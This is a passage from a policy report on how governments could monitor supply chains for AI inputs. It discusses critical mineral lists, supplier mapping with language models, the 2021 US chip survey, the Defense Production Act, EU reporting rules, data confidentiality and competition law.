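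The USGS list has also become too long to guide daily monitoring. It grew from 50 minerals in 2022 to 60 in the final 2025 version, according to the U.S. Geological Survey's *Interior Department releases final 2025 List of Critical Minerals* (2025). Nassar and colleagues had recommended six additions and two removals. The Interior Department made all six additions, removed nothing, and also added boron, metallurgical coal, phosphate and uranium. Some of the new entries reflected public feedback and advice from other agencies, as Casting Source's *New Critical Minerals List Published* reports.

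Part of the problem is that an expected loss of just over $2 million a year is enough to put a commodity on the list. Only 13 of the 84 commodities fell in the highest category, above $206 million. Federal financing probably plays a part too. An Energy Department listing makes more of it available to producers, according to *US designates helium as a critical material, citing its importance for semiconductors* (McDermott and St. John, 2026), so they have good reason to ask for a listing. In 2023 the Department of Energy received eight comments about boron and found too little data to support adding it. Two years later boron was on the Interior Department's list. An office that has to telephone suppliers would do better with a separate list of fixed length, say 15 inputs, that carries no subsidy.

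### The European chance-and-risk matrix

The Industrial Alliance on Processors and Semiconductor Technologies (ALLPROS) brings together chip companies, EU governments and the European Commission. Its supply chain group plots risks and opportunities on a chance-and-risk matrix, with estimated impact in millions of euros on the vertical axis and the resources needed to deal with each item on the horizontal axis. Items at the top right, which have a large impact and need many resources, are candidates for joint European action. This is a reasonable way to find problems too big for one company, but a poor way to decide what to do first, because the large risks that take few resources to remove are at the top left and should take priority.

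The alliance combines AI-generated figures with review by human experts. In *A Systematic Approach to Constructing a Chance-and-Risk Matrix for Semiconductor Supply Chains*, Salkić, Fichtl and colleagues (2026) tested a more systematic version on five members: Intel, Infineon, Texas Instruments, Air Liquide and Siltronic. The language model GPT-4o extracted risks and opportunities from the companies' public documents and merged duplicates. A formula then scored each item by its category, the age of its source and its links to past events.

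For example, a geopolitical risk has a category weight of 1.4. If its latest source dates from 2024, a discount for age lowers the score to 1.27. The language model then rates the risk's relevance to chipmaking and to Europe out of ten. Ratings of 9 and 7 raise the score by 30 per cent, to 1.65, before any addition for past events. For each company, an expert then picks and ranks the ten most important risks and the ten most important opportunities from the system's top 100 of each.

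The system produced 76,207 items. A second language model checked 500 of them and judged 76 per cent fully valid and 92.6 per cent at least partly valid. Agreement with the experts' ranking averaged 0.55 for risks and 0.72 for opportunities, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. For risks, it ranged from 0.24 at Siltronic to 0.97 at Infineon.

These results are weaker than they look, because each company had only one expert, who saw the system's scores before ranking the risks. Trade restrictions ranked among the main risks for all five companies, but the formula gives geopolitical risks one of the heaviest weights. The finished matrix also plots impact against urgency, each scored out of ten, so the test provides little evidence about estimates in euros. Nobody measured how many risks the system missed, and companies have little reason to publish their worst weaknesses.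 The method looks useful for sorting documents before experts meet, but it doesn't replace the experts.

### Mapping suppliers without asking them

*Predicting the Financial Impact of Supply Chain Risk* (Hur and Samtani, 2026) cites a global survey in which most companies understood their supply chain risks only as far as their direct suppliers. An outsider can piece together some of the rest. News reports and company websites announce contracts and partnerships. Customs statistics give the value and weight of goods moving between countries, usually without company names. Commercial databases list the suppliers and customers named in financial filings.

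*Reconstructing temporal multi-relational firm networks at scale using large language models* (Köse, Diem and colleagues, 2026) maps the chip industry using 170 million archived web pages. The researchers started with about 21,000 companies and used GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, to identify supply, partnership and ownership links. The resulting map connects just over 1,300 companies. Human readers agreed with the model on 88 per cent of the pages where it detected a business relationship. The model found 70 per cent of the pages where the readers had seen one.

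Comparing the web map with S&P Capital IQ, a commercial database, gives a rough idea of how many supply links are missing. For 493 companies that appear in both, S&P has 3,031 links and the web map has 1,692, but only 380 links are in both. The web map thus contains about an eighth of S&P's links. If it also contains an eighth of all the links that exist, the true total is about 13,500, and the two sources together have found roughly a third of them. Errors in the web map would make this crude estimate of the total too high, while the fact that both sources are more likely to include well-known relationships would make it too low.

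Tax records also suggest that the map made by Köse and colleagues misses many trading links. Köse and colleagues note that in countries where researchers can study sales-tax data, the average company has 30 to 50 trading links, and around 55 per cent of links change from one year to the next. Their map had about eight links per company in 2024, even counting partnerships and ownership. It also has no volumes, so it doesn't distinguish a supplier of half a plant's gas from a supplier of its office chairs. Newer language models would doubtless read the pages better, but they cannot find a supplier that no page mentions.

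Hur and Samtani used a network of this kind to predict how trouble at one company affects the accounts of others. Their network covers 15,186 companies, drawn mainly from a commercial database, and includes 15 years of accounts, trade, news and disaster data. For 116 chip companies, the average error in forecasting revenue one quarter ahead was $174 million, 24 per cent less than for the best model that forecast each company separately. Two quarters ahead, the advantage over the strongest alternative shrank to 4 per cent. For inventories, the figure that matters most in a shortage, the advantage was 6 per cent one quarter ahead.

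The forecasts cover six quarters ending in December 2024, before most of China's current controls. The model forecasts ordinary quarters better than competing models, but this does not show that it can forecast the effect of a cut-off, and Hur and Samtani have left tests against actual disruptions for later work. To be included, each of the 116 companies needed 60 quarters of complete accounts and at least two known suppliers and two known customers, which excludes many of the small or private specialists that a watch list most needs to cover.

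### The supplier nobody recorded

Each way of finding suppliers has its own cost and its own gaps.

| Source | Cost | Strength | Blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Websites and news | Low | Names, frequent updates | Unannounced suppliers, volumes |
| Customs statistics | Low | Quantities between countries | Company names, domestic sales |
| Commercial databases | High | Many named links | Small and private companies |
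| Sales-tax records | Hard to obtain | Nearly all domestic trade | Foreign suppliers |
| Company disclosure | Staff time at every company | Stocks, orders, volumes | Suppliers' suppliers |

Gaps in a public map can be large and hard to notice. A technical fault left TSMC out of the web archive that Köse and colleagues used, so they had to add its press releases by hand. Anyone who knows the industry would notice that TSMC was missing, but hardly anyone would spot a missing firm that purifies one gas.

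Such a firm can also make a supply chain look safer than it is. Suppose a chipmaker buys a gas in equal amounts from three companies, which gives a concentration index of 3,333. If all three get the gas from the same purification plant, the index is 10,000 one step up the chain. The chipmaker believes it has two backup suppliers, but it has none if that plant shuts down. Its own disclosure would not reveal this, because it knows only the three companies it buys from.

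To find the plant, someone has to ask the three suppliers where they buy. An agency can do this for the inputs at the top of its watch list, using the public map to decide which companies to approach. It can then repeat the question at each step of the supply chain until it reaches a step with many independent sources. The number of calls is manageable for 15 inputs, provided the companies are willing to answer.

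## Getting the data from companies

A government that wants to know how much gallium or helium its factories hold can make a one-time voluntary request, survey companies regularly, or legally require them to answer. In 2021 the United States asked the chip industry for voluntary answers while warning that it could compel companies to respond. More than 150 companies replied, but the big Asian manufacturers left out the data they considered most sensitive, and there is no sign that the results changed who received chips.

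### Five figures to ask for

Five figures for each input are enough to estimate how long a company could keep working after losing a supplier. The example uses a hypothetical chipmaker that buys a gas from two suppliers.

| Figure | Example |
|---|---|
| Stock | 1,200 kg |
| Use per week | 100 kg |
| Share by source | 60% from A, 40% from B |
| Orders placed | 100 kg a week |
| Time to qualify a substitute | 26 weeks |

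If A stops delivering, B still sends 40 kilograms a week, so the stock shrinks by 60 kilograms a week and lasts 20 weeks. Qualifying a substitute means testing another supplier's gas until the chipmaker trusts it not to spoil the chips, which takes 26 weeks here. For the last six of those weeks, the plant would have only B's deliveries, enough for 40 per cent of its normal output. An agency that knew only the stock and the weekly use would expect the gas to run out after 12 weeks.

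The orders help to detect hoarding. If the chipmaker starts ordering 200 kilograms a week while still using 100, it is either building up stock or inflating its orders to get a larger share of a scarce supply.

"Source" should mean the plant that purifies the gas, not the dealer that sells it. A company that doesn't know the plant can answer "unknown", and the agency should then ask the dealer.

The list leaves out prices and customers' names, which companies guard closely and the calculation does not need. The 2021 survey's question about customers caused much of the trouble.

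### The American chip survey of 2021

By the summer of 2021, carmakers had been stopping production lines for months because they could not get chips. Chipmakers suspected some customers of hoarding, and customers could not find out when their orders would arrive. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security had reviewed the chip supply chain that spring, and it now sought emergency clearance for a new survey, according to its *Supporting Statement for Risks in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*. It published the questions in the Federal Register on 24 September as *Request for Public Comments on Risks in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2021) and gave companies until 8 November to reply.

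The bureau wanted answers from American and foreign companies at every level of the supply chain, from chip designers and materials suppliers to distributors and final users. It asked producers which chips they made and where, which products had the largest backlog of orders, how many days of stock they held, and how they decided who got chips when demand exceeded supply. It also asked for the top three customers for each product and each customer's share of sales. It asked buyers which chips they found hardest to get. For each of these chips, it asked about past purchases, stocks and delivery times, and how much the buyer would purchase over the next six months if supply were unlimited.

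Answering was voluntary, but Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said in September that she would have no choice but to compel companies that did not comply. She was referring to her power under the Defense Production Act of 1950.

The strongest objections came from Taiwan and South Korea. TSMC's general counsel, Sylvia Fang, promised in October that the company would not give away sensitive information, especially about its customers. Taiwan's economy ministry offered to help companies that received unreasonable requests. South Korea's trade minister, Yeo Han-koo, told the US Trade Representative, Katherine Tai, that the questions were too broad and touched on trade secrets.

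These worries were reasonable. TSMC makes chips for companies that compete with each other, and a list of each customer's share of its sales would show them how their rivals were doing. Samsung and SK Hynix compete with Micron, an American company that was hoping for US subsidies. A customer who learned how much stock a chipmaker held would know how hard to bargain. Companies could mark answers as confidential but also had to file a public version, as the law firm King & Spalding explained to its clients.

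All three manufacturers replied by the deadline. TSMC said it had disclosed no data about specific customers. Samsung and SK Hynix reportedly also left out customers' names and grouped their figures by type of use. Raimondo did not carry out the threat. When the results came out, she said that the department had not got what it needed in a few instances and would go "company by company" to get it (Shepardson, 2022, *U.S. Commerce Dept says chips shortage to persist, will review some prices*).

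### What the survey found

The U.S. Department of Commerce announced its findings on 25 January 2022, about four months after publishing the questions. The main account is its *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information*.

| Result | Where the figure came from |
|---|---|
| Over 150 responses | Nearly all major chip producers, and buyers in several industries |
| Median stock down from 40 days in 2019 to under 5 in 2021 | Buyers, about the chips they found hardest to get |
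| Demand up by as much as 17% since 2019 | Buyers, about chips they had singled out |
| Factories running above 90% of capacity | The Semiconductor Industry Association's 2021 report |

Knight reported in *US Commerce Department report highlights alarming chip inventory levels* that the widely publicized fall in stocks was based on data from only 25 buyers. The data ran to September 2021, so they were at least four months old. A company with five days of stock would have used it up and replaced it about 24 times in that period.

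The department's own summaries also made the figure sound broader than it was. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Secretary Raimondo Announces Results of Request for Information on Semiconductor Supply Chain* described it as the median inventory "of chips", without mentioning that buyers had picked out their most troublesome ones. Chips that are hard to get will nearly always be low in stock, so the figure doesn't measure the stock of chips held by American industry as a whole. It still indicates risk, because a car factory stops when it lacks a single type of chip, however many of the others it has. If a foreign chip plant closes for two or three weeks, a customer with five days of that plant's chips will probably have to stop work.

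Higher demand explains little of the fall. A stock that lasted 40 days in 2019 would still last 34 days if use rose by 17 per cent, so the buyers must have held far fewer of these chips.

The 17 per cent figure is harder to trust. It came from buyers who knew the government was looking for ways to get them more chips, which gave them a reason to exaggerate, as they might when a supplier is about to ration. In her statement, Raimondo put the increase at up to 20 per cent without explaining the difference. The figure for factory use is probably sound, but the industry association had already published it, so the government did not need a survey to get it.

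The survey's most useful result was that the worst shortages were in older types of chip, such as the microcontrollers used in cars and medical devices, and in analog chips, which manage power and radio signals. An official who wanted to help hospitals or carmakers would have known which production lines to ask about.

There is no evidence that anyone's supply of chips changed as a result. The department promised to work with industry on particular bottlenecks and to look into unusually high prices charged by brokers, but none of its accounts of the results describes a chipmaker changing its allocation. The department did point to new partnerships between carmakers and chipmakers, but General Motors had announced its own in November, two months before the findings came out.

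The department made more use of the results in Congress, where it was seeking $52 billion for domestic chip production. Its press release was titled *Commerce Semiconductor Data Confirms Urgent Need*. Leopold (2022) disagreed in *How to Interpret Chip Supply Chain Data*, arguing that the data mostly confirmed continuing disruption to technology supply chains. Leopold had a point, because a new plant takes years to build and could not have helped a carmaker with five days of stock. Respondents did name factory capacity as the main bottleneck, though, which supports building more of it eventually.

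### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act lets the President steer private industry for national defence, such as by financing new production or requiring companies to fill certain orders first. Presidents have interpreted national defence broadly. Donald Trump, for example, used the law in October 2026 to raise oil output (Jeyaretnam, 2026, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*).

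As of early December 2026 the Act is in force, but most of it expires on 11 December unless Congress extends it again. Congress set that date in a temporary spending law (Congressional Record, 2026) that took effect in early September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Congress has renewed parts of the Act at least 53 times since 1950, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). It has let them lapse twice in the past 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and in October and November 2025.

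The survey power in section 705 lets the President, or an agency acting for the President, require any person to supply information needed to administer the Act, by regulation or subpoena if necessary. Officials can also inspect records and take sworn testimony. They must first define the scope and purpose of the inquiry and make sure no other agency already has adequate data. In most cases they must keep the answers confidential.

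A person who wilfully refuses can be fined up to $10,000 or imprisoned for up to a year. The fine alone would not deter a company the size of Samsung, but executives would presumably take prison more seriously. A bill before Congress, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026, would raise the maximum fine to $100,000 and extend the Defense Production Act to September 2031. A House committee approved the bill 41–0 in April, but by mid-August no senator had introduced a matching one.

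If the Defense Production Act lapses on 11 December, the government could lose its power to demand data while keeping its power to arrange cooperation. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) lists the provisions that outlast the deadline. The list includes the provision that lets competing companies make voluntary agreements to work together with government approval, but not section 705. However, section 705 itself grants the power to demand data while the Act is in effect and for two years afterwards. Government lawyers could therefore argue that surveys may continue, and a reluctant company could argue that they may not. An agency that expects to need data next year would be safer sending its questions before the deadline.

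Section 705 is also limited because most of the supply chain runs through Asia. American courts can enforce a demand against a company's US subsidiary, but they would struggle to obtain records in Taiwan or South Korea if those governments objected. Threatening to use Section 705 in 2021 may therefore have been more effective than using it would have been.

Governments also cannot compel companies to hand over data they do not have. In 2024 the Commerce Department used section 705 to survey American companies about older types of chip, many of which come from China. About half of the companies, including some defence suppliers, did not know where their chips came from.

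### The European Union's reporting duties

The EU's Critical Raw Materials Act, which took effect in May 2024, requires large companies to assess their supply chains at least every three years if they use certain "strategic" raw materials to make advanced chips, data storage equipment or other listed technologies. Large companies are those with more than 500 employees and a worldwide turnover above €150 million. In each assessment, a company must map where its materials are mined, processed or recycled, consider what might interrupt supply, and judge how vulnerable it is. If it finds a serious weakness, it must try to reduce it, for example by looking for other suppliers.

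The company keeps this assessment to itself, although a member state may require it to present the results to its board. Governments collect their data separately. Each member state must identify the main companies in its critical raw material supply chains, survey them regularly, and pass the findings to the European Commission. It must also report major events that could disrupt those companies' work.

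| | US section 705 | EU Critical Raw Materials Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Anyone the government asks | Large users of strategic materials; member states |
| When | Whenever the government asks | Every three years for companies; regular surveys by states |
| What it covers | Any goods relevant to national defence | Listed raw materials |
| Who sees the result | The agency that asked | The company itself; the Commission for survey data |

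The European duty addresses companies' poor knowledge of their suppliers, which the 2024 American survey exposed, because a company that has mapped its suppliers can answer questions about them quickly. It does little for early warning. Three years is a long time between assessments when China can impose export licences within weeks, and the government learns nothing about a company's stocks if the company keeps its assessment to itself.

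It also does not cover some of the inputs that AI needs most. Gallium and germanium are on the strategic list, but helium is only on the longer list of "critical" materials, so chipmakers do not have to include it in their assessments. Memory, lasers and lithography machines are outside the law because they are not raw materials. These are the rules as adopted in 2024, which the Commission proposed amending in December 2025 as part of its RESourceEU plan.

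### Choosing between requests, surveys and demands

A regular survey can produce supply data within days. The US Energy Information Administration asks refiners, pipeline operators and storage companies for their oil stocks as of each Friday morning and normally publishes the totals the following Wednesday. The chip survey took four months to do something similar. Oil is easier to count, since a barrel of crude can go to many refineries while a microcontroller may fit only one model of car, but the larger difference is that the oil companies know the form in advance and have staff who fill it in every week.

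| | Voluntary request | Recurring survey | Legal demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Companies that want to help | A fixed group, if they keep replying | Every company within the country's reach |
| Speed | Months | Slow to set up, then days | Months, or longer if a company goes to court |
| Honesty | Easy to leave things out or exaggerate | False figures tend to show up over time | Penalties deter lying but don't cure ignorance |
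| Burden | Heavy, but only once | Light each time, but permanent | Heavy, with lawyers involved |

Weekly reporting encourages honesty more than a one-off survey does, because a company's figures have to agree from one week to the next. Suppose a chipmaker uses 100 kilograms of a gas a week but reports using 150, hoping to get a larger share in a shortage. Its supplier delivers 100 kilograms a week, so to keep its figures consistent, the chipmaker would also have to report its stock falling by 50 kilograms a week, which an inspector could check.

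The categories in the table can overlap. The weekly oil survey is compulsory, which is partly why its coverage is good. For AI inputs, a short recurring survey on about 15 inputs would probably work best. It would be voluntary at first, but the agency could legally require answers from companies that refuse. Monthly answers would be enough in normal times, and the agency could switch to weekly ones for an input that becomes scarce. A company would supply at most 75 figures, and far fewer if it used only some of the inputs.

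The agency should resist adding questions, because companies are more likely to answer a short form carefully. Offices across government will want to add their own. Larger surveys are still useful when officials want to understand an industry rather than monitor it. In November 2026, for instance, the Commerce Department and the Pentagon announced a survey of about 500 manufacturing entities on what was holding back 3D printing in defence production, according to Newsroom America.

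### What AI companies reveal about future demand

A government can tell from stocks and current orders how bad a shortage would be this year. Suppliers deciding whether to build a factory need to know what customers will want in two or three years. For AI inputs, the most important customers are a handful of AI developers and cloud companies.

Those companies publish a lot, but little of it is in a form that suppliers can use. Listed cloud companies tell investors roughly how much they plan to spend on equipment and buildings. Their accounts give the total value of purchases they have committed to, which can combine chips with land, construction and power. Developers also announce deals by the electrical power the finished data centres would draw, measured in gigawatts. In September and October 2025, OpenAI announced plans for 10 gigawatts of systems with Nvidia, 6 with AMD and 10 with Broadcom.

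A gigawatt is a poor unit for planning a chip factory. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, equated 10 gigawatts with four to five million of the company's chips, a range that spans a million chips and doesn't include delivery dates. A memory maker would also need to know which generation of chip the customer will use, since each needs a different amount and type of memory. Nobody outside the deals could tell whether the 26 gigawatts were separate projects or partly alternatives to each other.

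For commercial reasons, AI companies don't disclose delivery dates, chip types, the location of some sites, or how much of each plan is a firm order. A supplier that knows a developer must open a data centre by June can charge more. Rivals could also use these details to work out when the developer's next big model is likely to appear. But a developer gains if suppliers build plenty of capacity, so it has an incentive to announce large totals while saying little about how urgent or certain they are. Public forecasts from AI companies should therefore be treated as upper limits.

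Chipmakers have started asking for better information themselves. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors in January 2026 that he was nervous about whether AI demand was real, because TSMC was about to spend more than $50 billion in a year on new capacity. He had spent months talking to TSMC's customers and to their customers, the cloud companies. That same month, memory makers were questioning buyers about their end customers. TSMC is large enough to get a meeting with any cloud company, but a firm that purifies gases or makes laser parts has to rely on what its customers choose to pass on.

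Electricity companies also receive duplicate requests. A developer looking for the quickest grid connection may apply to several utilities for one data centre, and each utility then plans for a customer that may never arrive. A 2025 Texas law requires large new users, generally those needing 75 megawatts or more, to disclose whether they have made a similar request elsewhere in the state. They must also pay at least $100,000 towards the study of their application. The fee is tiny compared with the cost of a data centre, so the disclosure is probably more useful. A similar rule for chip orders would require buyers to disclose whether they had placed the same order with another supplier, but not to share prices or designs.

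The US government came close to requiring forecasts from AI developers. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule under the Defense Production Act that would have made companies report every quarter on very large training runs and computing clusters, including those planned for the next six months. The rule was meant to serve national security and the safety of AI models rather than to protect supply. President Trump revoked the underlying order in January 2025, and the rule never took effect. Six months' notice would have been too short for building a chip factory, but packaging plants and memory makers could have used it to plan production, since it takes only about four months to get from fabricating a die to shipping the finished accelerator.

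A better forecast would separate firm orders from options and give both by quarter and type of chip for the next two or three years. Each developer could send its figures to an agency, which would remove duplicates and give suppliers the totals. Developers would want something in return, such as the expected output of packaging and memory. The Commerce Department recognised in 2022 that producers did not always have a clear view of demand and that buyers did not always know where their chips came from. Yet the companies that answered its survey got back little more than the public summary, 11 weeks after the deadline. Regular totals showing how many days the industry's stock of each input would last would give companies a much better reason to reply.

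## Protecting company data and staying within competition law

If a chipmaker reports that it has 10 days of helium left, its gas supplier could use that figure to charge it more. Suppose the plant loses $2 million for each day it stands idle, and no other supplier can deliver for 30 days. The plant would otherwise be idle for 20 days, so it would pay up to $40 million above the usual price for an early shipment. With 30 days of stock, it would pay nothing extra. The supplier doesn't know how much it can charge unless it learns the size of the stock.

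Disclosure can also lead to lawsuits. A customer may sue if sharing the figures breaches a confidentiality clause, and shareholders may sue if a company warned officials of a stoppage while telling investors that its supply was secure.

A company also has to consider what else the government might do with its answers. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which ran the 2021 chip survey, enforces export controls and runs the investigations that can lead to tariffs on national security grounds. It opened such an investigation into semiconductors in April 2025. Samsung and SK Hynix have memory plants in China that depend on US licences for American machines, so their answers about those plants would go to the bureau that grants the licences.

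The fear of tariffs has some basis. In December 2024, the Commerce Department published the results of its survey on older chips, and the US Trade Representative opened an investigation into Chinese chips. The investigation ended a year later with a decision to impose tariffs from June 2027. Companies that had told the government how many Chinese chips they used may have helped it justify those tariffs.

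### What US law protects

| Law | What it does | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Trade Secrets Act | Makes it a crime for federal staff to disclose business secrets without legal authority | Companies cannot sue under it |
| Freedom of Information Act, exemption 4 | Lets agencies refuse public requests for confidential commercial data | Does not apply to Congress |
| Defense Production Act, section 705 | Bars disclosure of survey answers that a company wants kept confidential | The President may release them in the interest of national defence |
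| Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act | Restricts data collected under a statistical pledge to statistical use | Officials cannot act on a named company's figures |

The Freedom of Information Act gives the public a right to request government records, but Exemption 4 protects confidential business information. The Supreme Court strengthened that protection in 2019, when it ruled in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* that a company need not prove that disclosure would cause it substantial competitive harm. Data count as confidential at least when the company normally keeps them private and the government has promised to do the same, so an agency should put that promise on the form it uses to collect them.

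Most of these laws restrict only what the government publishes, which does little for a company worried about tariffs. The Energy Information Administration, for example, keeps refiners' answers to its weekly oil survey from the public but must give them to other federal agencies that request them for official use. Only the statistical law prevents the government from using a company's answers against it. Officials who wilfully disclose those answers face up to five years in prison. The law also prevents officials from using the answers to help the company, so if a survey under that law showed that a plant had four days of helium left, the agency could not use that information to send it a shipment.

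The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies that share data on cyberattacks from lawsuits over the sharing, exempts the exchange from antitrust law, and bars regulators from using the data to penalise lawful conduct. A temporary extension keeps these protections in place only until 11 December, and banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend them through 2035, as DiMolfetta reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026). Supply data has no equivalent protections. A similar law for AI inputs could let officials use company figures to relieve a shortage while forbidding their use in tariff or licensing decisions.

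Hackers can steal company data even when the law requires an agency to keep it confidential. In 2023, hackers based in China read Commerce Secretary Raimondo's emails. An agency can limit the damage from a breach by collecting few figures, storing names separately, and deleting company-level data once it is too old to be useful.

### Three ways to hold the data

The simplest design is a government office that sees every company's figures. It can phone a company to check an odd answer and warn a plant that is about to run out of an input. But it also concentrates the risk of leaks and misuse.

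A trusted third party, such as an industry body or an accounting firm, can collect the figures and release only totals. Chipmakers already share sales figures this way through World Semiconductor Trade Statistics, an industry organisation that has collected members' figures and published totals for decades. A third party has no power over tariffs, but a court or an agency can order it to hand over its files.

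Totals also protect company data poorly when there are few companies. Suppose the three makers of high-bandwidth memory hold 50, 30 and 20 units of stock, and the third party publishes the total of 100. The largest maker can subtract its own 50 and learn that its rivals hold 50 between them. If it has a good estimate of one rival's stock, it can work out the other's fairly well. With only two makers, subtraction would give the rival's exact stock. Totals therefore reveal the most at chokepoints, where the need for information is greatest. Publishing a range, such as "30 to 90 days of cover", reveals less.

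Secure multiparty computation lets companies calculate a total without revealing their individual figures. Each company splits its figure into random pieces that add up to the original and sends each piece to a different computer.

| Company | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 | True stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | −65 | 15 | 40 |
| B | −30 | 45 | 10 | 25 |
| C | 20 | 5 | −15 | 10 |
| Sum | 80 | −15 | 10 | 75 |

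Each computer adds up its own column and publishes the sum. The three sums add up to 75, the industry's stock, but no computer has enough information to work out what A, B or C holds. Real systems use arithmetic that wraps round like a clock, so that a single piece reveals nothing about the size of the original number. Each company's figure stays secret as long as the computers' operators do not pool their pieces, so the operators should be organisations with different interests, such as a ministry, a university and an industry body.

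Danish sugar-beet farmers used this technique in 2008 to trade production contracts. About 1,200 of them submitted bids. Without the technique, the bids would have revealed the farmers' costs to Danisco, the only company that bought their beet. The farmers worried that this would weaken their bargaining position, much as a chipmaker does.

| | Government office | Third party | Encrypted computation |
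|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees company figures | Officials | The third party's staff | Nobody else |
| Can question an odd answer | Yes | Yes | Only with automatic checks |
| Can warn one exposed plant | Yes | If its contract allows | Only if designed to |
| Main weakness | Misuse by the same government | Subpoenas, leaks | False figures |

Encrypted computation is best suited to finding duplicate orders. The three big memory makers could submit encrypted order books, and the system could flag a customer that had ordered 150 units across all three but declared a need for 50, without showing any maker the others' books. The makers would first have to agree on common names for customers and products, which may well be harder than the cryptography. Encrypted computation can't correct bad questions or false answers, and a published total reveals just as much however it was calculated.

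A government office is probably still the best choice to hold company data on stocks of the 15 or so inputs on a watch list, because someone has to be able to call the plant that is running out. The office should be separate from those that handle tariffs and licences.

### When competitors may exchange information

Companies risk breaking competition law when competitors see one another's figures, directly or through an intermediary. A company that reports its stocks only to a government office isn't exchanging information with competitors.

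In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Fixing prices or output is a crime, with up to ten years in prison for individuals. Exchanging information without agreeing to fix prices or output is not automatically illegal. Courts consider how concentrated the market is, how recent and detailed the data are, and whether the exchange is likely to raise prices. In *United States v. Container Corporation* (1969), the Supreme Court ruled against cardboard box makers who told one another, on request, the latest price they had quoted to a customer, even though they had not agreed to charge a particular price.

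Until 2023, American companies had a rough safe harbour for sharing information with competitors, written for health care but widely used in other industries. It covered surveys run by a third party, with data more than three months old, at least five contributors, and no contributor accounting for more than 25 per cent of any figure. A survey of high-bandwidth memory makers would not have qualified, because there are only three. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew that guidance in 2023, partly because software can now extract competitors' plans from old or pooled data. In December 2024 they also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which left companies to work out the limits from court decisions. In early 2026 the agencies asked for public comments on new guidance.

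Recent enforcement suggests that the agencies worry about competitors sharing data that is current or can be traced to a particular company. In 2023 the Justice Department sued Agri Stats, which collected detailed figures from meat processors and sold reports back to them. The department alleged that processors could identify one another in the supposedly anonymous data and used the reports to raise prices. The department's 2025 settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, would let the company train its models only on private data at least 12 months old. Year-old figures would be useless for warning of a shortage, so a scheme for AI inputs needs a different safeguard, such as letting only officials see current data.

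European Union law is stricter about exchanges of information that aren't part of a wider agreement. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty forbids agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition, and the Commission can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover. The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat some exchanges, such as those about future prices or current and future production capacity, as infringements even without proof that they affected the market. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice confirmed, in a case about Portuguese banks, that an exchange of information can be an infringement by itself.

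| What competitors exchange | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Prices or output, as part of a deal to fix them | Crime | Infringement |
| Future prices or capacity, without such a deal | Courts weigh the effects | Usually an infringement |
| Each company's current stocks | Risky in a concentrated market | Risky in a concentrated market |
| Old data or broad totals | Usually lawful | Usually lawful |

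The EU can allow competitors to cooperate in an emergency. In April 2020 the Commission told makers of generic medicines that they could coordinate to prevent shortages of hospital drugs, provided they kept records and didn't discuss prices. In general advice that month, it favoured having companies send data to a trade association or public body, which would identify gaps in supply without passing individual companies' figures to competitors.

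### The memory-chip cartel and the 1986 agreement

Memory makers have misused shared data before. Between 1999 and 2002, makers of DRAM agreed on prices for large customers such as Dell and Compaq. They also exchanged data on their sales to those customers to check that they were all keeping to the agreed prices. Samsung, Hynix (now SK Hynix), Infineon and Elpida pleaded guilty in the United States and paid about $730 million in fines. Micron took part but avoided a fine by cooperating. In 2010 the European Commission fined nine companies a total of €331 million over the same cartel.

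Cartels need this kind of information because each member gains by secretly undercutting the rest. Data on current sales expose this cheating, and data on capacity would expose cheating on an agreement to limit output. The three companies that now make all the world's high-bandwidth memory were involved in the cartel.

In 2018, buyers sued Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, alleging that they had jointly held back production to raise DRAM prices. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2022 because companies in a concentrated market may independently follow one another's public statements. The buyers would have had a much stronger case if the three companies had also exchanged capacity plans in private. A badly designed information scheme could therefore expose honest companies to lawsuits, as well as help dishonest ones collude.

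Collecting the data through a government doesn't remove the risk to competition. In the mid-1980s, American chipmakers accused Japanese rivals of selling memory chips below cost. Under the US-Japan semiconductor agreement of 1986, Japanese companies sent their production costs to the US Commerce Department, which used them to calculate a minimum price for each company's chips. Japan's trade ministry monitored costs and export prices, and in 1987 it pressed its chipmakers to cut output.

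DRAM became scarce and expensive in 1988. Demand for computers was growing fast, and economists disagree about how much of the shortage the agreement caused, but price floors and production cuts probably made it worse. American computer makers paid more for memory, while the Japanese companies the agreement was meant to restrain earned large profits. An agency that collects data on stocks should therefore have no role in setting prices or output, and its forms should leave out production costs.

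### A lawful route for nuclear fuel

Besides sending figures to an official, competitors may have to compare needs, swap deliveries or plan new capacity together. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act allows this through a voluntary agreement, a government-approved plan that gives competing companies a defence against antitrust suits when they cooperate under it. Companies then carry out the agreement through detailed plans of action. The most developed current example is a consortium for nuclear fuel, much of which the United States buys abroad.

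| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 23 May 2025 | Executive Order 14302 directs the energy secretary to seek voluntary agreements |
| 25 August 2025 | The Energy Department publishes its rule |
| 23 October 2025 | The consortium holds its first meeting |
| 17 November 2025 | The department publishes a draft agreement, with a week for comments |
| 12 December 2025 | The Justice Department approves the agreement |
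| 17 April 2026 | The Justice Department approves a revised agreement and the plans of action |
| 23 April 2026 | Publication allows both to take effect |

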